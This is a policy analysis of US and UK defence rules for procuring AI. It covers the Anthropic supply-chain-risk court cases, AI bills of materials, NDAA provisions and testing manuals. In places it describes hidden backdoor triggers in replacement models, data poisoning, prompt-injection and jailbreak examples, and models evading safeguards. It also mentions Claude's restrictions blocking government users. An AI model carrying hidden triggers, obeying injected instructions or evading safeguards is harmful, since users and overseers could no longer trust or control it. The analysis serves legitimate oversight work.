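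Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It said it could not see DoD's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model DoD had already deployed. Amodei repeatedly offered to help DoD move to another supplier.

During the litigation, DoD put less weight on the danger of a sudden shutdown and more on future versions of Claude. Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it, and DoD feared that Anthropic might deliberately corrupt a replacement. DoD and its cloud providers test each new model before use, which should reveal many changes in behaviour but could miss a well-hidden trigger. Tests could miss such a trigger in any AI company's models. DoD conceded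 that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models, which left its argument that it could not trust Anthropic as a company.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because DoD had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set one designation aside on 27 August 2026. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

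| Question | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | 10 U.S.C. 3252, for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What must DoD fear? | Sabotage or other covert subversion | Sabotage or other manipulation, whatever the motive |
| Why did DoD act? | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
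| Did DoD deal properly with milder measures? | No, it never discussed any | Yes, it could choose a clean break |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The different definitions explain much of the split. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny. But the courts also drew opposite conclusions about DoD's motives. Lin noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. She found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority relied instead on the fact that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that DoD acted only when the contract talks failed, according to extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*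 (2026).

The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well. But Anthropic shapes what Claude will do through training, and the judges thought DoD could not avoid this by keeping an old version forever. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes their finding that DoD "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks. The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users before. Lin had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

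Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and subversion, not restrictions that a contractor stated openly and enforced honestly. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any replacement for Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, also argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

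Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, takes the opposing view, arguing that a military cannot plan properly when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This argument does not depend on a fear of sabotage. It is a good reason for DoD to choose another supplier, which Anthropic accepted DoD was free to do. It is harder to say whether it also justifies barring other contractors from using Claude in their work for DoD.

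On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

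### Different records for origin and terms of use

A model's origin and its supplier's terms can each create a risk, even when the other is sound. If a contractor downloads a Chinese model under a licence that permits any use, the developer might have hidden a backdoor in it but cannot withdraw or change the downloaded files. With Claude, DoD knew the developer and had vetted it, but depended on it for permission and for future versions.

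A buyer needs a model's lineage and the names and owners of its developers to check whether its origin is banned. It also needs the licences and contracts, in case the terms are unsuitable, and needs to know whether the supplier can change or withdraw the model later. A bill of materials that records only the name "Claude" would let the buyer check the model's origin, but not its terms or whether the supplier can change or withdraw it.

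### Finding Claude in military systems

After DoD decided to remove Claude, its organisations and contractors had to find out where they were using it. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), citing Breaking Defense, reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to search their systems and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September.

The removal took longer than DoD had planned. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that as of 11 September classified work was still due to move off Anthropic's models by October. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC, reported in early October that DoD had stopped using Claude. The original target was the end of August, and the reason given for the delay was that Claude was part of several systems. One of these, the Maven Smart System,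 a data platform run by the software company Palantir, used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence.

Maven shows that a list of DoD's direct suppliers is not enough to find every use of a company's model, because a search for contracts with Anthropic would miss a model that reaches DoD inside another company's product. If Palantir and every other contractor had supplied an AIBOM, DoD could have searched the AIBOMs for Claude and found the affected systems in minutes. Replacing Claude would still have taken time, because a different model may respond differently to the same instructions and needs new tests.

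An AIBOM lists what a product contains, so it would not normally reveal that a subcontractor's engineers had written the software with Claude's help. Whether those engineers had to stop using Claude depended on the designation's exact scope. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a commentary from the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue there did not stop contractors from using Claude under a general licence to write software for DoD. It also did not cover their work for other customers. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Until contractors knew this, a cautious firm would have had to search its entire business for Claude, not just the products it sold to DoD.

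## What US defence contracts require

US defence contractors must protect certain government information on their own computers, and they may not use DeepSeek's AI on defence work. Congress has not enacted a general requirement for contractors to list the models and datasets in the systems they sell, although House members proposed one in 2025 and 2026. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 instead ordered DoD to write security rules for AI. Those rules will affect a supplier only once they appear in its contract.

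### From a statute to a subcontract

Suppose DoD is buying the reconnaissance drone, and Congress wants every firm that handles the vision model to protect it from theft. The duty would normally reach those firms in five steps:

1. Congress passes a law that directs the secretary of defense to impose the requirement.
2. DoD writes a clause and adds it to the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), usually after publishing a draft for comment.
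3. A contracting officer puts the clause into a new contract, and the prime contractor accepts it by signing. Older contracts normally stay as they are unless both sides agree to change them.
4. If the clause requires flow-down, the prime contractor writes the same duty into its contract with the vision subcontractor, which writes it into its contracts with the labelling firm and the survey company.
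5. Each firm assesses its own compliance or has an outside assessor do so.

The duty binds only parties to the contracts, which excludes the developer of the open-weight model and the maintainers of the inference library because they have signed nothing. Many clauses also exempt ordinary commercial products, which could exempt the AI company whose language model writes the reports. Because DoD has no contract with the subcontractor, it normally has to rely on the prime contractor to enforce the clause.

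### Self-assessment and false claims

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is DoD's scheme for checking how well contractors protect unclassified government information. Firms that hold only routine contract information assess themselves against 15 basic requirements. Firms that hold more sensitive material, such as technical drawings, must meet 110 requirements written by NIST, and DoD planned to require many of these firms to be certified by an outside assessor. A senior official at each firm affirms every year that it still complies.

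In the drone project, a CMMC assessment would cover who can log in to the server that holds DoD's test footage and whether the subcontractor encrypts the footage. A subcontractor could get a perfect score and still deliver a poisoned model, because the assessment would not cover where the original vision model came from or whether it contains a backdoor.

A firm that misrepresents its compliance risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. It may have to pay up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Reckless disregard for the truth is enough for liability, even without intent to defraud, but an honest mistake is not. Employees who know about the misrepresentation can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. A subcontractor never bills DoD, but it can still be liable if its false statement causes the prime contractor to submit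 a false claim.

The contractor MORSECORP reported a self-assessed cybersecurity score of 104 to DoD in 2021, on a scale from minus 203 to 110. In 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was minus 142, but it did not correct the record until 2023. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

The same law would apply to a false AIBOM if a contract required one and the falsehood mattered to DoD's decision to pay. Suppliers unsure which model theirs derived from would have a strong reason to write "unknown", since a confident guess could cost them money. AIBOMs would then be more accurate but possibly less complete. DoD would also have to detect the false entry, and a false claim about a parent model is much harder to spot than a missing password policy.

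### Section 1512 and the threats it names

Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 act gave DoD 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists seven threats the policy must address. The examples below apply them to the drone project.

| Threat in section 1512 | Example |
|---|---|
| Model serialisation attack | A downloaded Pickle file runs harmful code when the subcontractor loads it |
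| Model tampering | An intruder changes the weights before delivery |
| Data leakage | An outsider obtains the detections sent to the AI company |
| Adversarial prompt injection | Instructions hidden in a document make the language model leave a convoy out of its report |
| Model extraction | A competitor collects the model's answers and trains a copy |
| Model jailbreak | A user words a request so that the language model ignores its restrictions |
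| Supply chain attack | Somebody replaces the inference library with a malicious version |

The list is not exhaustive and omits, for example, poisoned training data, which appears in section 1513. The policy must also cover testing, auditing, monitoring, training for DoD staff, and the use of frameworks that industry already recognises.

DoD also had to review its existing practices and report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must cover AI software that DoD staff use with or without permission, including models from companies based in or operating from "foreign countries of concern". This could show Congress how many Chinese models outside the DeepSeek ban are in use. The report must also identify gaps in DoD's defences and any further powers the department needs.

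Section 1512 governs DoD's own conduct and creates no contract clause. It would affect suppliers indirectly, for instance if DoD's new policy required programme offices to reject models in Pickle format.

### Section 1513 and the parts it covers

Section 1513 is more important to suppliers because it directs DoD to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI, and then to amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" to require contractors to follow it.

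AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) defines covered technology very broadly, as any AI system that DoD acquires and all the components involved in developing and deploying it. The definition explicitly includes source code, model weights, details of the methods used, development data, and the software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy. For the drone, this would cover the vision model's weights and the program that tests them. It would also cover the survey company's images and the labels, which DoD never receives.

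The definition of a covered firm is much narrower. It includes only firms that have a contract or other agreement with DoD under which they develop, deploy, store or host the technology. The prime contractor clearly qualifies. The labelling firm holds covered data but has no agreement with DoD, so the framework would cover it only if the new clause required flow-down, which Section 1513 does not mention. Without flow-down, the framework would not cover the firms that do much of the work on the drone's training data.

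The framework must address the following risks and practices:

- insider threats and other risks from DoD's workforce
- staff training on AI security
- supply chain risks, including counterfeit parts and poisoned data
- deliberate tampering
- theft or accidental exposure of models and data
- continuous monitoring and incident reporting
- commercial products that could do the monitoring

Protection must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could cause. DoD must give priority to the most capable AI systems that attackers are likely to want, and the strictest requirements must resemble those for national security systems. Capability is a reasonable guide to what spies want to steal, but a poor guide to the harm a component could do if it failed. The drone's small vision model might rank low because a thief could download something similar for free, yet a hidden trigger in it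 could get soldiers killed.

Neither section requires a supplier to tell DoD what its system contains. The drone subcontractor could restrict access to its model weights, vet its staff and monitor its network without disclosing which open-weight model it started from. Congress did not order DoD to include a bill of materials in the framework, though DoD could decide that good security practice calls for one.

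### The deadlines and the CMMC route

In *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring points out that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract clause. DoD only had to send Congress an update by 16 June 2026, the same day its policy under section 1512 was due. The act does not require DoD to publish the June update or the August report, so suppliers may first learn what DoD has decided from a draft clause.

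AI security requirements may take years to reach defence contracts, judging by the history of CMMC. Crowell & Moring recount that CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020, and that DoD did not finish the rules until autumn 2025. At the same pace, AI security requirements would reach contracts in late 2031, by which time many of the models that worried Congress will be obsolete. DoD could move faster because Section 1513 requires it to build on existing frameworks, including CMMC and NIST's security publications, as far as feasible.

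CMMC has since become harder to rely on. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War (2026), as DoD now also calls itself, suspended Phase II of the scheme with immediate effect. Phase II would have made outside certification a condition of winning many more contracts from 10 November. Phase I self-assessments remain compulsory. DoD also began reviewing the whole scheme, with the aim of fielding equipment faster, making it easier for small and non-traditional firms to compete, and replacing "bureaucratic compliance" with security measures that suit firms of different sizes.

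The suspension does not repeal section 1513, and DoD could attach AI requirements to something other than CMMC. But if it added them to CMMC as it stands, most suppliers would probably assess themselves. Self-assessment is particularly weak for AI because checking a claim that nobody poisoned the training data requires records, expertise and often access to the data, whereas an official can check a claim about passwords by looking at the firm's computers. The review could also change CMMC so much that DoD would have to redesign any AI rules already written to fit it.

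### The first attempt at a bill of materials for AI

In July 2025, the House version of the fiscal 2026 act would have required a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI, according to a trade press report (Friedman, 2025, *House lawmakers to mark up major defense policy bill*). House and Senate negotiators replaced the requirement with a passage in the joint explanatory statement, which accompanies the act, saying that DoD's SBOM policy should cover AI where feasible.

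*FY 2026 NDAA*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that section 5 of the act gives the explanatory statement the same effect as one from a formal conference committee. The committees that authorise DoD's budget could question officials who ignored it. But it is not a statute or a contract clause, so a contractor cannot breach it. The words "where feasible" also leave DoD free to conclude that listing a model's training data is not feasible.

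### The Bynum amendment

In May 2026, the House Armed Services Committee published its cyber subcommittee's proposals as *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The proposals dealt with AI incidents, rapid deployment and autonomous weapons, but none of their sections required a bill of materials.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bynum (2026) proposed in June, would have barred DoD from awarding, renewing or extending a contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first submitted an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". The contractor would also have had to maintain the bill of materials so that an updated copy could be delivered within 48 hours of a request.

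The word "functional" reflects how much more the bill would cover than a list of parts. Besides models, datasets and software dependencies, it would include:

- the accounts, permissions and credentials that the AI system uses
- what each AI agent can read, write and execute
- the configuration of the safety filters and of any tools connected through the Model Context Protocol
- who changed each component, when and why
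- measures of performance such as accuracy and speed
- the chips, storage, networks and cloud regions on which the system runs

The amendment would have filled some of the gaps in the G7 list. It would have required a stated country of origin for every dataset, and a drone maker would have had to report the accuracy of the drone's vision model.

Collecting all this in one file creates its own risk, because an attacker who obtained the file would know how to reach the system and which filters to avoid. To address this, Bynum would have required DoD to issue guidance within 180 days on storing the bills, covering access controls, digital signatures, secure sharing and central repositories. Central storage makes the bills easier to search, but it also gives a foreign intelligence service a single, very attractive target.

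### Twelve fields for every dataset

Bynum's amendment lists 12 fields for each dataset, which match the 13 that Friedman and Leiserson propose except that supporting documents are left out. It also lists eight of the nine model fields in Friedman and Leiserson's starting group, and again omits supporting documents.

The important difference is that Friedman and Leiserson would leave four of the 12 dataset fields for later, whereas Bynum would have required them all at once. The table uses invented entries to show how the drone subcontractor might complete the fields for its public dataset of aerial photographs.

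| Field | Friedman and Leiserson | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Now | Public aerial dataset |
| Version or date | Now | 2024 release |
| Location | Now | Repository address |
| Integrity reference | Now | Hash of the subcontractor's copy |
| Sensitivity | Now | Public |
| Licence | Now | Commercial use allowed |
| Supplier | Now | Hosting site |
| Creator | Now | University team that compiled it |
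| Data origin | Later | Several mapping sites; others unknown |
| Data lineage | Later | Unknown |
| Country of origin | Later | Unknown: many contributors |
| Processing history | Later | Subcontractor's cropping recorded; earlier changes unknown |

The amendment does not state whether "unknown" is an acceptable answer. If it is not, DoD could not buy the drone until somebody traced thousands of photographs, and it could buy almost no system built on a large language model. But accepting "unknown" would let a supplier win the contract with a bill of materials full of gaps. A workable rule would have to specify which fields may be unknown and what the supplier must do to try to fill them.

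The 12 fields would also apply to data that a model uses while running, including live feeds from other programs. A language model that searches the web could use thousands of sources in a day, and it is impossible to list them all in advance.

### Before the award and within 48 hours

The amendment would have required the first bill of materials before DoD awarded the contract. This suits a finished product better than one the contractor has yet to build. When the drone maker bids, the fine-tuned vision model does not exist, and DoD has not yet handed over the test footage for training it. The drone maker could list only the open-weight model and the datasets it intended to use.

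During the contract, 48 hours would be too short for a prime contractor to work out what a bill of materials should contain, though it could send one it had already prepared. It would need up-to-date bills from its subcontractors before any request arrived, so it would have to require them in its subcontracts. The amendment places the duty on "the contractor" and does not mention subcontractors, so DoD would have had to decide whether the DFARS clause should require flow-down.

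The amendment's scope is another difficulty, because it has no minimum contract value, no exemption for small firms or commercial products, and no waiver. It covers "goods or services that utilize artificial intelligence", which could include catering from a firm that uses a chatbot to plan menus. DoD might have narrowed this when writing the clause, but the amendment's text gives it little room to.

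Bynum's amendment would also have required DoD to ensure, within 180 days, that its existing SBOM rules applied to the software underpinning AI systems. This requirement was close to the explanatory language of 2025, but it would have been binding and had a deadline. A year after enactment, DoD would have had to report to Congress on progress and on the feasibility, necessity and cost of adding bills of materials for AI to its main process for buying software. The amendment did not require DoD to estimate the cost of the functional bill itself.

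### What happened to the amendment

The House could not vote on Bynum's amendment as a floor amendment. Under the rule for debating the bill, members could offer only amendments on a list from the House Rules Committee, and Bynum's is not on it.

The committee allowed several milder proposals. One would direct DoD to issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on insider threats and espionage. Another would have DoD assess how well existing security frameworks protect AI data centres from foreign spies. A third would have the government's auditors examine how much firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party take part in defence contracts and supply chains. A stricter proposal would give certain critical contractors 72 hours to report any hardware, software or firmware linked to Chinese entities that they find in covered networks. The proposal's summary does not mention AI, but a Chinese open-weight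 model could arguably count as software.

The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text the two chambers had negotiated. Negotiators can add provisions that neither chamber voted on, so the outcome of Bynum's amendment in July does not rule out a similar duty in the final act. She had placed her amendment in title XV, which covers cyber matters, so that is the first place for a contractor to look for such a duty.

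Section 234 of the negotiated *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets up a pilot programme for automated tools that manage data security in AI systems. Such tools generally look for sensitive data and check who can access it. They could help DoD find where its test footage has gone, but they would not produce a record of how a supplier trained a model.

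### A Senate bill for the largest AI contractors

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) proposed a different kind of disclosure. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that their bill would apply to companies that have AI deals with DoD worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. DoD would have 180 days to write the reporting rules.

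The companies would have to describe their security practices and say who has access to their models' weights and training. They would also have to disclose suspected security incidents, past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt, and any unauthorised access or sabotage. Each company would certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model.

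These rules would give DoD information that a bill of materials normally lacks. If an engineer with access to the weights turned out to be working for a foreign government, DoD could ask which models that person had been able to alter. Regular certification also suits companies that often change their models, because each certificate would be a recent signed statement that the government could hold the company to.

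But the bill mainly covers the security of the company rather than the provenance of its products. It would also exclude most of the drone's supply chain. In 2025 DoD gave four frontier AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, which could be large enough to meet the bill's threshold. The vision subcontractor's and labelling firm's contracts would be far too small.

### What applies in December 2026

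| Measure | Status | Effect on a supplier of AI components |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek's AI | In force | Must not use it on DoD contracts |
| CMMC Phase I | In force | Assesses its own protection of government information |
| False Claims Act | In force | Pays damages for knowingly false statements that lead to payment |
| CMMC Phase II | Suspended since 13 July | Outside certification does not expand as planned |
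| Section 1512 | Law that governs DoD | None directly |
| Section 1513 | Law that directs DoD to write rules | Must follow the framework once its contract says so |
| SBOM policy for AI | Explanatory statement of 2025 | None unless DoD puts it into contracts |
| Bynum amendment | Not on the House's list for debate | None |
| Banks and Gillibrand bill | Proposed in October | None unless enacted |

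An individual programme office can demand more than this. DoD can negotiate a bill of materials into the drone contract today, and a prime contractor can demand one from its subcontractors without waiting for a DFARS clause. But a subcontractor working for five prime contractors might then have to answer five different sets of questions about the same model.

### Cost, small firms and speed

Michael Duffey, the under secretary responsible for acquisition, said that suspending Phase II would keep a strict baseline "while removing paralyzing costs". DoD's announcement gives no figures, but the department's estimates for the 2024 CMMC rule support the concern about small firms. They put the cost of a three-year cycle of outside assessment at about $105,000 for a small firm and $118,000 for a larger one, not counting the cost of fixing any problems. A large prime contractor would hardly notice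 such a sum, but it might lead a ten-person company that makes vision software to sell to other customers instead.

Losing such companies could also harm security, since DoD would depend on fewer suppliers. Self-assessment avoids the expense but gives DoD little protection against a firm that misjudges or misstates its own security, as the MORSECORP case shows. A reasonable compromise would be for DoD to pay for assessments of a random sample of small firms, so that every small firm faces some chance of inspection.

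In Section 1513, Congress already requires the secretary to weigh any slowdown in AI development against the security benefits, and to tailor the rules narrowly to each firm's technology and tasks. A company that only stores a model should therefore face different requirements from the one that trained it. This is sensible, but DoD could easily give too much weight to delays, because they are easier to measure than the benefit of keeping a backdoor out of a drone.

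Documentation can also save time, as it would have when DoD had to find where its systems used Claude. Documentation costs a supplier least if the engineers keep the records during training.

The cost depends heavily on which fields a rule requires and when. Most firms could afford to provide Friedman and Leiserson's starting list, with unknown entries allowed, and it would let DoD search for a compromised model. Requiring the country of origin of every photograph would cost far more, and for many datasets no firm could determine it reliably at any cost. DoD could reserve such demands for systems whose failure could kill people, whatever the value of the contract. This would exempt a catering firm with a chatbot but cover a firm that labels the images used to train a drone's vision model to recognise trucks.

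## How the records are used for approval, updates and incidents

Officials need a system's records when they approve it, when a supplier changes it and when somebody finds a fault. DoD's testing manual calls for model cards and data cards, but it does not cover language models. DoD wants to field new commercial models within 30 days of their release, although its approvals usually take three months or more.

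### Testing the drone's vision model

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) explains how military testers should evaluate AI-enabled systems in realistic conditions. It focuses on supervised learning, so it covers the drone's vision model. It excludes generative AI until better test procedures exist, so it does not cover the language model that writes the reports.

The manual distinguishes four sets of data:

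| Dataset | Purpose | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Developer and testers |
| Validation | Helps the developer adjust the training settings | Developer and testers |
| Test | Measures what the finished model can do | Developer and testers |
| Independent test | Measures performance in operational conditions | Testers only |

The independent test set must not share any examples with the other three sets. It must include conditions that are new to the model, and it may include faulty inputs. For the drone, these could be trucks in snow and video from a damaged camera. The testers need to know which images the subcontractor used to rule out shared images, so a supplier's poor dataset records weaken the test.

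Each programme's test strategy must include a data card and a model card. If testers read in the drone's model card that few training images show snow, they know to collect more snow scenes. The manual also requires them to consider what happens when a developer compresses a model for different hardware, as the drone's subcontractor did.

Testers depend on the contract for much of this information. The manual tells them to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to the training data, the weights and the training settings. If DoD signs the contract without these terms, the prime contractor may refuse access or charge extra for it. The manual does not ask for a bill of materials, so a model card could report the vision model's accuracy in detail without naming the model it was derived from.

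The manual requires survivability testing to include data poisoning, misleading inputs and attempts to extract information. As Courtney complains, however, it does not make deliberate attacks a formal stage of testing the model itself.

### What an assurance case adds

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough to field in a stated range of conditions. Courtney takes the definition from another DoD testing office and describes assurance cases as part of the manual's process, although the manual never uses the term. For the drone, part of the argument might look like this:

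| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The drone carries the model that the testers examined | Signed hashes of the compressed files | Someone may have stolen the signing key |
| The model misses fewer than 3 percent of trucks in daylight | Independent test | The test trucks may not resemble the enemy's |
| The model does not derive from a banned one | Declared lineage, comparison of weights | The testers may not have the true parent |
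| Nobody poisoned the training data | Labelling records, relabelled sample, trigger scan | A few hundred bad images could escape all three |
| Operators notice when the model fails | Trials with drone crews | Crews may be less attentive in combat |

A bill of materials supplies evidence for the first and third claims. It also limits the conclusion to the model version it lists, because an argument about version 1.4 gives little assurance about version 1.5.

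The second claim shows how much the required evidence can vary. Suppose the model finds every one of *n* test trucks. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of such a perfect result would be (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The testers can find the highest miss rate that still gives a perfect result at least 5 percent of the time:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p is approximately 3/n

100 trucks, no misses:    p is about 3 percent
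1,000 trucks, no misses:  p is about 0.3 percent
```

A service that accepts 100 trucks and one that insists on 1,000 are therefore asking for very different levels of confidence.

### Approvals that stop at the service boundary

Each US military service sets its own standards for statistical methods, sample sizes and attack tests. Courtney finds that one service's certification therefore carries no formal weight with another, even when both want to use a model for similar purposes. If the air force had a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the navy's testers would not even have to read the air force's results. The army has a similar problem internally, because approval for its office network does not cover devices in the field.

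Some repetition is sensible, because a model that works on aircraft engines may fail on turbines, and a vehicle detector trained in Ukraine may fail in a desert. But the second service should not have to establish again who made the model or which licence applies, since those facts do not depend on where the model is used. A bill of materials that accompanies the model would save the most work on these checks.

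Courtney proposes a joint certification board with three tiers:

| Tier | Systems | Process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries, office automation | Automated scans and benchmarks within 72 hours |
| 2 | Intelligence aids, logistics, predictive maintenance | 15-day review of how a model certified by one service fits another |
| 3 | Autonomous weapons, targeting, combat systems | Full assurance case, judged by a joint authority |

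The tiers depend on use, so a model can move between them without its weights changing. The drone's vision model would be in tier 2 while analysts use it to search video, but would move to tier 3 if a gun crew started aiming at the vehicles it marks. The record would have to state the approved use, and someone would have to notice if soldiers used the model for anything else.

The 72-hour process is the riskiest part of the proposal. An automated check can compare hashes, search for known software flaws and look for the names of banned developers, but it cannot detect whether a supplier has falsified the record of which earlier models a model was built from. This may be acceptable for a program that summarises only non-sensitive documents, but a similar program might also be given war plans. The tier should therefore depend on a program's access to sensitive data as well as its task.

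The services may resist giving up their authority. Courtney suggests returning it to them if the board misses its published deadlines during its first 18 months.

### The assessment framework due in June 2027

The US Congress has ordered a standard method of assessing AI models, though it may not solve this problem. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team led by DoD's Chief Digital and AI Officer to write the method by 1 June 2027, and DoD to assess all its "major" AI systems with it by 1 January 2028.

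The framework must cover performance, testing, security, ethics, how long an assessment takes, and documentation of how developers made the models. DoD could make an AIBOM part of the documentation. The framework must also let DoD use assessments by other government agencies. Section 1533 does not explicitly require the army to accept the navy's assessments, only "mechanisms for collaboration" between parts of DoD.

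A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 DoD users a year and its failure or compromise would have serious consequences, among other conditions. A drone flown by 200 specialists would fall outside the definition even if its errors could kill people. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users and recommends that Congress ask how DoD will assess them.

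They also criticise undefined terms such as "governance structures", but accept that detailed standards in a statute would soon go out of date. The number of users is a reasonable measure of how widely an error could spread, but a poor one of how much harm each error could do. Adding a separate test for systems that help select targets would be better.

### What the UK asks of suppliers

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) puts more emphasis on the supply chain. Its *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, applies to all defence projects that include AI. It requires AI from outside suppliers to meet the same level of confidence as AI that the MOD develops itself, and the Ministry of Defence (2025) repeated this rule in an answer to Parliament.

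| Question | DoD Manual 5000.101 | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover language models? | No | Yes |
| What should accompany a model? | Model card and data card | Assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses |
| What about the sources of training data? | Data card; access depends on the contract | Documented provenance for all training and test data |
| What about open-source and other third-party parts? | Testers seek the supplier's assurance documents | Supplier must argue convincingly that they do not undermine confidence |
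| When do testers repeat their work? | When a change meets criteria set by the programme | After updates, for both old and new behaviour |

JSP 936 requires the provenance record to cover data from collection until the AI uses it, and explicitly includes third-party data. Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out the drone's vision model, because the developer of the original open-weight model never described its training data. It would also rule out most large language models.

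The MOD's cover note leaves some room for compromise by describing the document as in many ways an "aiming point". A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply later. The MOD could therefore accept the undocumented model after extra testing. That is probably the only workable approach today, but a project could keep planning to comply for years without doing so.

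A team that wants to reuse or retrain a model must have enough information to understand the risk. JSP 936 also requires a model trained on classified data to carry at least the same classification as the data, a question the security agencies' guidance leaves open. The MOD tells its teams to check whether foreign export controls could stop them from maintaining or modifying a model, a concern for any ally that buys American AI.

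An industry handbook explains how to apply these rules. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it treats assurance as a repeated process and introduces "system cards", which describe the risks and environment of the whole system. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warns that the risks of AI can be hard to quantify in an aircraft's safety case. It sees no general solution at present without changes to the surrounding design. For the drone, this could mean adding a separate, conventional program that prevents a collision regardless of the vision model's output.

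### New models within 30 days

In a memorandum signed on 9 January, Hegseth directed the Chief Digital and AI Officer to enable deployment of the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" (Department of War, 2026). A supplier that cannot update its product that quickly may therefore lose the contract.

Before software can run on a military network, an official has to grant an authorisation to operate, a formal acceptance of its security risks. Courtney reports that authorisation routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. If a company releases a new model every three months and authorisation takes six, the company will have released two newer models by the time users receive the first.

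ChatGPT's addition to GenAI.mil, DoD's internal AI platform, suggests how long it can take to add a new supplier. DoD announced in December 2025 that ChatGPT would soon join the platform. By June, OpenAI expected a launch within weeks (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It went live on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing. The case does not directly test the 30-day rule, because DoD was adding a new supplier, which should take longer than adding a new version of an approved model.

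Hegseth's memorandum creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. It could waive parts of the testing manual but not section 1533 or the ban on DeepSeek. Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay. He suggests GenAI.mil could help by letting DoD authorise the platform once instead of every model on it.

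The memorandum justifies the hurry on the grounds that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Delay does have drawbacks, including for security, because users may have to keep an old model with known faults. But the balance depends on the use. Moving too fast is far more dangerous with a new vision model, which can cause deaths by mistaking ambulances for tanks before anyone notices the fault, than with a new chatbot that drafts travel forms badly.

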